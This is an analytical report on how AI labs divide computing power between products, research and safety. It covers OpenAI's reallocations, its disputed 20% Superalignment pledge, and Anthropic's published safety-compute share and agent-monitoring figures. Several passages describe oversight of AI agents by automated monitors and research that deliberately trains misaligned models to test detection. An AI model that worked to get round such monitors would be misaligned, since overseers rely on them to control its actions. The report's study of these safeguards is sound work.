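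The better evidence about compute came two months later, when the Financial Times interviewed ten current and former OpenAI employees (reprinted in the Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). They said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that, over several months, researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests refused or got too few credits to test their ideas properly. The teams behind Sora and the older image generator DALL-E also felt neglected.

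Three senior people had left over the change of strategy, according to the article, but computing power was among the reported reasons for only one of them, Jerry Tworek. He had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and wanted to study continual learning, in which a model learns from new data over time without forgetting what it knew. People close to him said that the leadership rejected his appeals for more computing power and staff, which ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. When he left in January, Tworek said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", which The Decoder read as a dig at Altman's focus on products.

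Pachocki's objections were mainly scientific. People familiar with the dispute said he disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. If he was right, refusing the chips was good research management. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the refusal came from scientific judgment or commercial pressure, because ChatGPT also needed better language models.

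The other two departures involved different issues. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, was responsible for protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. Two people familiar with her exit said that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission. She joined Anthropic after leaving. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that his team was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

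Chen rejected this whole account. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment" and includes hundreds of projects that reach beyond any single product. His statement is hard to test. Research probably took between a half and two-thirds of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so if Chen meant a majority of all compute, at least three-quarters of research compute must have counted as long-term. That would require a broad definition of long-term research, presumably one that includes most work on language models. His critics were complaining about research outside the main work on language models, which can have too few chips even while total research compute grows.

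This makes the dispute more relevant to long-term progress than the loan of chips in March. A loan delays research by days or weeks. If OpenAI had been refusing to fund whole approaches for months, the loss would depend on whether one of them would have worked, and no one could see that loss in the company's accounts or its research share.

Some observers think the trade was worth making. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that asking who had the best model was "the wrong question". She believes OpenAI's advantage now lies in the habits of its hundreds of millions of users, which are harder for a rival to take away. On her view, chips used for ChatGPT are also an investment, which makes Altman's decision to put free users ahead of new API customers easier to understand.

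### The end of Sora

OpenAI resumed work on Sora only briefly. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it was closing the video generator, and it named compute as one of the reasons. A spokesperson said that "as we focus and compute demand grows", Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026).

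When OpenAI shut down Sora, demand was surging for its other products. Sora's audience had peaked at about a million daily users soon after the app came out in September 2025, then fallen by more than half. Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and business software. In *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, Heath (2026) pointed out that chips making Sora clips were unavailable for Codex or the enterprise products. He added that Fidji Simo had spoken enthusiastically about Sora only seven weeks before the shutdown. According to The Information, OpenAI's staff had complained that the app was a drag on computing resources.

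Altman had earlier defended Sora in an interview with the investment firm a16z. He had just argued that, apart from the benefits to research, society and technology "have to co-evolve" when the interviewers brought up complaints that OpenAI was spending "precious GPUs" on the app. By March he was telling staff, in a memo that Parekh quotes, that closing Sora would free compute to run a new model code-named Spud.

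*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had already diverted Sora's processing power to Spud when it announced Sora's closure. The app was to close on 26 April. The API was to stay open until 24 September, giving developers six months to replace it.

OpenAI also cancelled all its training runs for new video models, The Decoder reports. The Sora team had proposed training one to make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided that this would cost too much. The chips therefore came from both video research and a product, and most of those that anyone has traced went to serving a different product. Unlike the loan of chips for the image generator, this move was permanent.

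Closing Sora probably freed only a small share of OpenAI's compute. Sora was losing about $1 million a day, less than 1% of the $137 million a day OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 (about $50 billion for the year). Its computing bill must have been somewhat larger than its loss, because it had some revenue, and the cancelled training runs would have added more. If OpenAI gave up a famous product for a few per cent of its compute, it was either very short of chips or had other reasons as well.

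OpenAI had several reasons to close Sora. The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting also mentions copyright trouble and a worry inside the company that videos that looked low-quality would damage its brand. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The closure also ended Disney's planned $1 billion investment, before Disney had paid any of it. With plentiful compute, OpenAI might have kept the declining app running to preserve the Disney deal, or it might have closed it a few months later anyway.

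### Anthropic's limits and the SpaceX contract

Anthropic's surge in demand was larger, relative to its plans, than any of OpenAI's, and most of it came from paying customers. The company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Businesses and Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accounted for much of the growth.

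Dario Amodei told developers on 6 May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of "80x" in the first quarter, causing "difficulties with compute" (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Eightyfold annual growth is about threefold in a quarter, while tenfold annual growth is about 1.8-fold in a quarter, so Anthropic ended the quarter with nearly 70% more demand than it had planned for.

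Anthropic rationed access to its products. Pro and Max subscribers got less use of Claude Code at peak hours, and developers ran into limits on how fast they could send requests to the Opus models. Customers complained loudly. On 6 May, Anthropic removed the peak-hour reduction, raised the Opus limits and announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, as Axios reported in *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic expected to have more than 220,000 Nvidia chips there, drawing over 300 megawatts, within the month.

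The rent is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into use, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). If neither side ends the agreements early, the full-price months alone will cost about $44 billion. The full rent comes to $15 billion a year, nearly a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of May 2026.

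Dividing the fee by 220,000 chips gives about $7.80 per chip-hour, several times the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI assumes for older training runs. The true price is lower because the agreements also cover part of a second site, Colossus 2, though SpaceX did not state how much of it. Still, Anthropic was evidently willing to pay a high price for chips that were already running.

Anthropic's cheaper alternatives were slow to arrive. It had arranged to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and investors committed $34.5 billion to pay for them, much of it before revenue rose sharply. But according to Hutcheson, the systems arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.

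It is unknown whether Anthropic's researchers also lost chips, but the accounts suggest that they kept most of them. Downing reports an estimate that serving customers took less than a third of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and customers were hitting limits for part of that time. If Anthropic had moved just a tenth of the remaining compute to customers, it could have raised its serving capacity by at least a fifth. Some of those chips may have been unsuitable, and the company may have moved others earlier in the spring. Still, a lab that put customers above everything else would not have turned away so much paid work while using most of its compute for other purposes.

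Anthropic met its surge in demand with chips that a competitor was not using well, and the deal does not seem to have taken computing power that SpaceX's researchers needed either. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes a post in which Elon Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because his lab had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

### Which response comes first

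The labs' responses fall into four kinds.

| Episode | Took chips from research | Rationed users | Delayed or dropped a product | Bought capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator, March 2025 | Yes, amount unknown | Yes | Delayed features | Too late for the surge |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Unknown | Yes, new API customers came last | None known | Planned to double the fleet in five months |
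| "Code red", December 2025 | Reportedly moved them between research projects | No | Delayed several | Not part of the response |
| Sora, March 2026 | Yes, from video research | Video users lost the product | Dropped Sora | Not part of the response |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Unknown | Yes | None known | Yes, within weeks |

Labs' choices during a surge depend largely on how quickly each option takes effect. A lab can lower a usage limit or stop an experiment within hours. Winding down a product takes weeks or months if developers have built on it, and new data centres take years. In the first days of a surge, managers therefore have to restrict either customers or researchers. Anthropic could get more computing power within weeks only because SpaceX had a whole data centre that it wanted to rent out.

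The type of customer may also matter. Programmers and businesses were paying Anthropic enough to cover the SpaceX contract three times over, while free users making pictures brought OpenAI little revenue. OpenAI, whose surge was less profitable, is the only one of the two whose leaders admit to taking compute from research. With only two labs to compare, that could easily be chance, and Anthropic may also have taken compute from research without saying so.

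Altman proposes building so much capacity that nobody has to choose. "No one wants to make that choice, so let's go build", he wrote in September 2025, in a blog post quoted by The Decoder. He was writing about the choice between curing cancer and tutoring every child, but the argument would apply equally to researchers and customers. So far, adding capacity has not removed the need to choose. OpenAI's computing capacity grew at least threefold during 2025, yet a year after the image surge the company was closing Sora to free up chips. Each increase has allowed OpenAI to offer products that need more computing power to more people, whose use has then taken up the added capacity.

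### The missing comparison

Nobody knows what would have happened in any of these episodes without the surge or the change of priorities. No lab kept a similar team of researchers on its full allocation for comparison, and none has published what its researchers had planned to do with the chips they lost.

OpenAI released GPT-5 a little over four months after the image surge, so it is the natural place to look for damage from the surge. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), although every earlier GPT had used more than the one before. Epoch AI attributes the drop to new methods of training models to reason, which gave much better returns than more pretraining and cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. OpenAI scaled up these methods on a smaller model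 until going further would have taken more experiments than it had the compute or time to run.

So OpenAI's researchers were short of compute for experiments in the same months that the company was lending some of it to customers. The loan could have slightly worsened or delayed GPT-5. But Epoch AI blames competition and the difficulty of the new methods, and does not mention the image surge. It also estimates that OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise by about 80% that year, which would be far more than a loan of a few weeks. Customers and investors attracted by products such as the image generator helped to pay for that increase.

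Researchers' complaints about chip shortages are weak evidence on their own that a product launch took chips from research, because researchers are short of chips nearly everywhere. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a large research group at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was that "they want more GPUs", and that he spent much of his time trying to get them. If even Nvidia, which designs the chips, cannot give its own researchers enough, OpenAI may have refused a request for reasons other than a product launch. The reports that OpenAI favoured one kind of research over another are more informative, because they concern which researchers went short.

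The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. OpenAI's executives give many interviews and its staff talk to journalists, so outsiders hear about its shortages. Another lab could move a tenth of its research chips to serving customers for two weeks without leaving a public trace.

There is even less evidence about safety work. None of the accounts of these episodes gives how many chips safety teams had before or after. When Altman said OpenAI had borrowed compute from research, he did not say which teams it came from. Vallone's departure is the closest example of a safety team losing out to the product, but the people who called her mission impossible did not say she lacked chips.

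On the day OpenAI announced it was ending Sora, Altman gave up direct oversight of safety to concentrate on raising money and building data centres. Safety moved into the research organisation under Mark Chen, who is also responsible for making the models more capable. If OpenAI borrows chips from research again, the safety teams' chips will be among those it could take, and Chen will have to decide whether to protect them.

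## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give a fifth of its compute at the time to research on controlling future AI systems. Less than a year later it broke up the team created for this research, and people familiar with the team said the team had received far less than a fifth. OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. The two sides disagree about both how many chips the team should have received and what OpenAI had promised.

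### The announcement

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to find ways to make AI systems follow human intentions even when the systems are much smarter than people. OpenAI hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

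The research plan needed a lot of compute. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at a very large scale. Along the way, the team would use AI systems to help judge work that people cannot easily check, and would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

Readers could take the 20% in several ways. "Secured to date" leaves out chips that OpenAI secured later, but might include chips that it had already reserved for later years. "Over the next four years" could describe when OpenAI would use the compute or when the compute would arrive. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which suggests that the phrase describes when the compute would arrive. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*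 (2023) quotes a post in which Leike said, without giving a date, that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

OpenAI was also unclear about who would get the compute. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". It said the new work would add to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. The most natural reading is that any team could use the compute, but only for research on aligning superintelligent AI.

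### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports accounts from about six people familiar with the team. They said the team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and never received anything close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra GPU time, which OpenAI called "flex" compute. Executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

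The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. According to one of the six, the shortage of compute kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", he wrote, and it was getting "harder and harder" to do the research (CNN, 2024). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities until he "reached a breaking point". Altman replied that Leike was right that there was "a lot more to do", without confirming or denying that the team had lacked chips.

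A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, based on hundreds of pages of internal documents, found that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. It is unclear whether this is a percentage of the July 2023 compute or of the larger fleet OpenAI had by 2024. If the figure counts chips, the older hardware would make the team's share of computing power even smaller. For example, 2% of the chips would supply only about 0.7% of the computing power if they were a third as fast as the average.

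These accounts agree, though Fortune and the New Yorker may have relied on some of the same people. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and some had lost an argument over resources. But they took a risk by speaking, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back the equity of former staff who criticised it. Nobody has published a competing figure for the team's compute. The Superalignment team therefore very likely got much less than 20%.

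### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In a letter to Altman on 22 July 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to put 20% of its computing resources into safety research and, if so, what steps it was taking (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered yes, and said in his letter that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) gives no figure for how much compute the company had used so far. Altman said much the same as Kwon in a 1 August post quoted by NDTV, and by then there were four versions of the pledge.

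| Statement | 20% of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Four years | Aligning superintelligent AI |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | Its computing resources | None given | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Computing resources it had secured | Several years | Safety work across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | None given | Safety work across the company |

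OpenAI's announcement did say that many teams would contribute, so the Superalignment team's 1% or 2% doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Other teams could have used the rest, but none of these accounts identifies another team that was doing research on superintelligence with anything close to that much compute.

Kwon's reply also broadened the purpose of the pledge. In 2023 OpenAI had distinguished the new research from its existing safety work on current models. Under the 2024 wording, testing ChatGPT for harmful answers could count towards the 20%. Altman described the work even more loosely, telling the New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

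OpenAI does not seem to have published the percentage it has spent, under either definition. It published a different 20% figure in August 2026, when it said that a new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The system covers only the riskiest work. If that work used 10 of every 100 units of compute, monitoring it would take 2 more, or about 2% of the new total. Anthropic has since published its own safety share.

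### How a kept promise can shrink

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth. The three differ widely in the first year, but as OpenAI's total compute grows, all of them soon become a small share of it.

This example measures compute in units, each equal to one hundredth of OpenAI's July 2023 fleet running for a year. It assumes the fleet grew fourfold every July, which is close to the growth Epoch AI estimates. In the last column, safety gets 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth.

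| Year beginning in July | Fleet | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | Mostly in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2024 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 2025 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.06% |
| 2026 | 6,400 | 0.31% | 0.08% | 0.27% |
| All four years | 8,500 | 0.94% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

Even on the most generous of these schedules, safety gets less than 1% of the compute OpenAI uses over the four years. To keep safety's share at 20%, the company would have to provide 1,280 units in the fourth year instead of 20. On the two less generous schedules, it has to provide 20 units in total, which the whole fleet could supply in about 27 hours by the fourth year.

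A small share of a huge fleet may still be a lot of compute, and much alignment research uses small models. But some of the team's plans involved training models, and the models worth testing kept growing. If research takes three-quarters of the fleet and a final training run takes a tenth of that, the run uses about 7 units in the first year and 480 in the fourth. Twenty units would cover nearly three such runs in the first year but only 4% of one in the fourth.

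How bad the New Yorker's figure looks also depends on the base. If the figure is a share of the July 2023 compute, the team got 1 or 2 units, which matches only the schedule that leaves most of the compute for the end. If it is a share of the fleet during the first year, the base would have averaged a little over 200 units, assuming steady growth. One or two per cent of that is between 2 and 4 units, not far below the 5 that an even schedule requires. Work by other teams could have made up the difference.

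The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could have given the team very little compute in its first year and still technically keep the promise. That defence would be stronger if the company had told the team about such a schedule. OpenAI would also need people to use the compute. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 at least eight more researchers who worked on the safety of advanced AI had left, including co-founder John Schulman.

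### Where the chips went instead

The accounts are much stronger evidence that executives refused the team chips than of their reasons for refusing. Leike's best-known remark, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", was about the company's culture. He did not say that the chips his team wanted had gone to serving customers, although OpenAI had announced that same week that it would offer GPT-4o, its most powerful model yet, to the public for free, which was bound to increase the load on its chips.

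The computing power that the safety team was denied more likely went to other research than to products. McGrew ran research, so the requests he turned down were presumably competing with those of other research teams. Research also took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so it had far more chips than serving did. Product demand could still have mattered indirectly, by leaving research with fewer chips to divide. The distinction between research and products is also blurred, because the models OpenAI was training were its next products.

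Five of the sources in Kahn's report said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman and the staff revolted until Altman came back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources said he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win it compute. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. A surge in demand may also have made the shortage worse, though none of the sources named it as the cause. Days before he was fired, Altman had announced a pause in new sign-ups for ChatGPT's paid plan because use had exceeded OpenAI's capacity.

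OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted that the research was worth the computing power. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that they preferred testing models under development to working out how to make much more powerful ones safe. Research managers are entitled to make such judgements, as Pachocki did in the dispute with Jerry Tworek, but in this case OpenAI had publicly promised the computing power.

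A simpler possibility is that the team could not have used a fifth of OpenAI's compute. It had about 25 members at the end. OpenAI had very roughly 48,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2023, if its compute grew fourfold a year to reach Epoch AI's estimate for late 2024. A fifth of those would have been nearly 400 per member. That may have been more than the team could use, but it does not explain why executives refused the team's requests when its share was still far below 20%.

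The growth of its fleet gave OpenAI a reason to delay keeping the promise. With three-quarters of the fleet in research, 20 units would have been 27% of research compute in the first year but only about 7% in the second. By Greenblatt's formula, taking that much from capabilities research would have slowed software progress by about 13% in the first year and 3% in the second. A manager under pressure to keep up with other labs could avoid the larger slowdown by waiting a year, but the safety researchers would have lost a year of a four-year programme.

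OpenAI told CNN that breaking up the team and moving its members into other research groups would help the company reach its superalignment goals. Holmes raised the same possibility in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Alignment researchers who sit with the people training the next model can try their methods on it and share the chips used to train it. But this arrangement makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much of the compute is for safety, and the researchers no longer have a leader whose job is to ask for more.

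Safety research also arguably depends on the company's business for its compute. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified about the closure of its safety teams at a trial in May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that a lawyer cross-examining her asked whether she understood that AI development needed massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. Without those deals, OpenAI would have had much less compute to promise to safety work. That is a good reason for a safety team to want the company to sell products, but it does not settle how the company should divide its compute.

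### What a checkable pledge would specify

A lab could avoid most of this dispute by making a more exact promise. For example, it could promise that in every quarter until the end of 2030 it will use at least a fixed share of all its compute (say, 5%), measured in H100-equivalent hours, for listed kinds of safety research, and that an outside auditor will publish the result.

A lab should pledge a percentage of the compute it has now, updated each quarter, or safety's share will shrink as the fleet grows. It also has to choose whether that percentage applies to all its compute or only to research compute. Suppose a lab with 100 units moves 10 of its 50 research units to customers during a surge. A pledge of 10% of research compute then falls from 5 units to 4. A pledge of 5% of all compute stays at 5, so capabilities research bears the whole cut. Pledging a share of all compute therefore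 protects safety research better, but it also ties it to sales. A lab that expanded its fleet by half just to serve more customers would have to give safety research 50% more compute, even if its models were no more dangerous.

A short accounting period prevents the lab from leaving nearly all the promised compute to the last year. OpenAI already reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, so a quarterly minimum would have fitted that schedule. A strict minimum could waste compute, since a team may need few chips while designing a large experiment and many while running it. The lab could let the team carry unused compute forward for a quarter or two, increasing the amount at the rate the lab's fleet is growing.

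The definition of safety research probably gives a lab the most leeway in meeting the promise. If a lab uses 2 of every 100 units of compute for alignment research, 6 for testing models before release, and 12 for training them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, it can report a safety share of 2%, 8% or 20% for the same allocation, depending on how many of these it counts as safety. Fixing a list of eligible work in advance would stop the lab from choosing the definition after seeing the numbers. Publishing the amount for each category would be better still, because readers could then apply their own definition.

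An auditor could do much of the checking from records the lab needs anyway. The software that assigns jobs to chips can log which team ran each job, on what hardware and for how long. The auditor would convert the hours on old and new chips to a common unit, add them up, and inspect a sample of jobs to see whether they were labeled accurately. The lab would not have to publish the experiments.

The auditor should also count refused requests, because a low share of compute might mean either that the safety team had few ideas worth testing or that executives kept refusing its requests. In OpenAI's case the refusals are more informative than any percentage, and outsiders know of them only because staff were willing to risk their equity. A lab could go further and let the head of safety use the promised compute without asking managers who need the same chips for their own projects.

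If OpenAI has kept its records, an auditor could still check the 2023 pledge when its four-year period ends in July 2027. The company would first have to say which version of the promise it means.

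## Measurements of safety's share from inside a lab

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic released the figure on 17 September, five days after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Until then, outsiders had no way to check how much a lab spends on safety research, as Park (2026) points out in a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

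### Anthropic's three measurements

Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute, the company's group on AI's effects on society, wrote the publication. At a workshop, outside experts looked for flaws in the proposed measurements.

The first measurement is the share of Anthropic's research that AI does. The company uses an AI model to grade pieces of work by how automated they are. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated with people on over 90%. It did none of the work entirely on its own. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that leading means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research.

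The second measurement covers Anthropic's oversight of its own agents. About 30,000 of them were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors checked all their actions and blocked 0.002%, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

The third is the division of compute, which Anthropic measured from 13 to 20 July. Besides the 6% for safety, it reported a figure of 12% that two accounts interpret differently. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took 12% of research compute. Park says 12% is safety's share of AI-led research, which would mean that Claude's own projects devoted twice as large a share of compute to safety as Anthropic's research as a whole. EconoTimes' version seems more likely, because it also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to research agents, and a lab would have to know how much they use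 before setting such a limit.

If that is right, Claude led about a quarter of the work but used an eighth of the compute. The figures come from different months and measure different things, work and chip time. A large training run that people direct can use more chips than thousands of small programming jobs.

Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted by Wheatley). It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. The evaluators would monitor these measurements, among other things.

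### What falls inside the 6%

A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, determined which compute counted as safety. According to Park, an outside check would require Anthropic to publish the definition of each category along with the results, and someone to rerun the classifier on a random sample.

The sample matters because small shares are easy to get wrong. Suppose safety's true share is 6%, and the classifier labels 90% of safety work and 2% of other research as safety. The measured share would be 7.3%, and about a quarter of that would be mislabelled research.

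How a lab defines safety and capabilities work could matter even more. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield try to define capabilities work for use in laws or voluntary limits. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research pass as something else. A lab that followed their rule would report a lower safety share than one that counted borderline work as safety.

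Live monitoring of customers' requests may fall outside the 6%, since it is part of serving. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses invented figures to show how a lab might report its compute. In the example, capabilities research takes 64% of the total, other research 4%, and classifiers that guard against misuse another 4%. The other research is about 6% of research compute, the same as Anthropic's figure for safety. Counting the classifiers as safety work would double the reported safety compute without any change in what the lab does.

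Monitoring of Anthropic's own agents is harder to classify. It protects the company from its own models, which sounds like safety work, but the computing power it uses rises with the number of agents, and most of those agents are presumably doing capabilities research or ordinary programming.

Safety training inside a main run could also go uncounted. A lab may teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in the same run that teaches it to write code, and a classifier that gives each run a single label would count the whole run as capabilities research. If a final run took 10% of research compute and a tenth of that run was safety training, counting that training would raise safety's share by one percentage point, from 6% to 7%.

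None of these additions would bring the figure close to a third or a half of research compute. But they could plausibly double it, so comparing two labs' figures would mean little unless both used the same definitions.

### One week in July

Large experiments come in bursts, so a single week is a poor guide to a year. If a safety team used 12% of research compute in one week of every four and 4% in the others, its average would be 6%, but its share would not be 6% in any single week. Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as they stood on 15 July, in the middle of the measured week. If the company ran many of its safety tests around that date and counted them as safety work, the week's figure may be higher than usual.

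One week of data also can't show what happens to safety's share of compute during a surge. That would take weekly figures from before, during and after the surge, along with the share used for serving.

Such a series could show safety's share of all compute falling while its share of research compute stays the same. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because Anthropic's accounts and its September publication may define research differently. Suppose research takes 70% of all compute and safety takes 6% of that, so safety has 4.2% of the total. If the lab then moves ten percentage points of the total from research to serving, and safety keeps its 6% of research compute, safety's share of the total falls to 3.6%.

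| | Safety's share of all compute | Units, fleet of 100 | Units, fleet of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at 70% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 16.8 |
| Research at 60% | 3.6% | 3.6 | 14.4 |

If the fleet grows fourfold in a year, safety ends the year with 14.4 units, more than three times the 4.2 it started with but 2.4 fewer than it would have had without the move. If that growth is steady, the team has less compute than it started with for only about six weeks.

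Safety's share of research compute can mislead in this situation. If managers took all ten points from capabilities research, safety would keep its 4.2 units, and its share of research compute would rise from 6% to 7%. A lab could publish that as an increase even though the safety team had gained no compute. Safety's share of all compute would stay at 4.2%, which describes what happened more accurately.

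Even these low percentages amount to a lot of compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $770 million a week. If two-thirds of that went to research, 6% of the research spending was about $30 million a week. By a similarly rough estimate, 4.2% of the fleet Anthropic had at the end of 2025 would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI probably had about that many in total when it promised a fifth of them to safety.

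### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

How much safety compute a lab needs depends partly on how fast its models improve, and Anthropic let an outside organisation, METR, investigate its rate of improvement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

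Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

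METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

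Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons for this lower estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

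A program can check the answers to well-specified tasks, but not the results of much safety research, such as work on whether a model is hiding something. The estimate therefore does not show whether safety work also sped up. If it did not, safety researchers now have about half as long as before to study each step in capability.

That would already have mattered the week Anthropic measured its compute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

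### Did AI or compute speed up the research?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written article, adds that METR saw no serious bottleneck in compute for experiments.

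Barlark also quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR, less reassuringly, that people there were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on writing code. These statements are compatible if Anthropic can keep giving its researchers more chips. Researchers may always want to run more experiments than their compute budget allows, even while it grows fast enough to speed up their work.

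Karthik Tadepalli's objection starts from that growing budget. METR ruled out training compute as the cause but did not, on his reading, rule out the compute that researchers use for experiments. He uses Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the price of chips stays constant, the lab should expand research compute *K* times too. Progress then speeds up by

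*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

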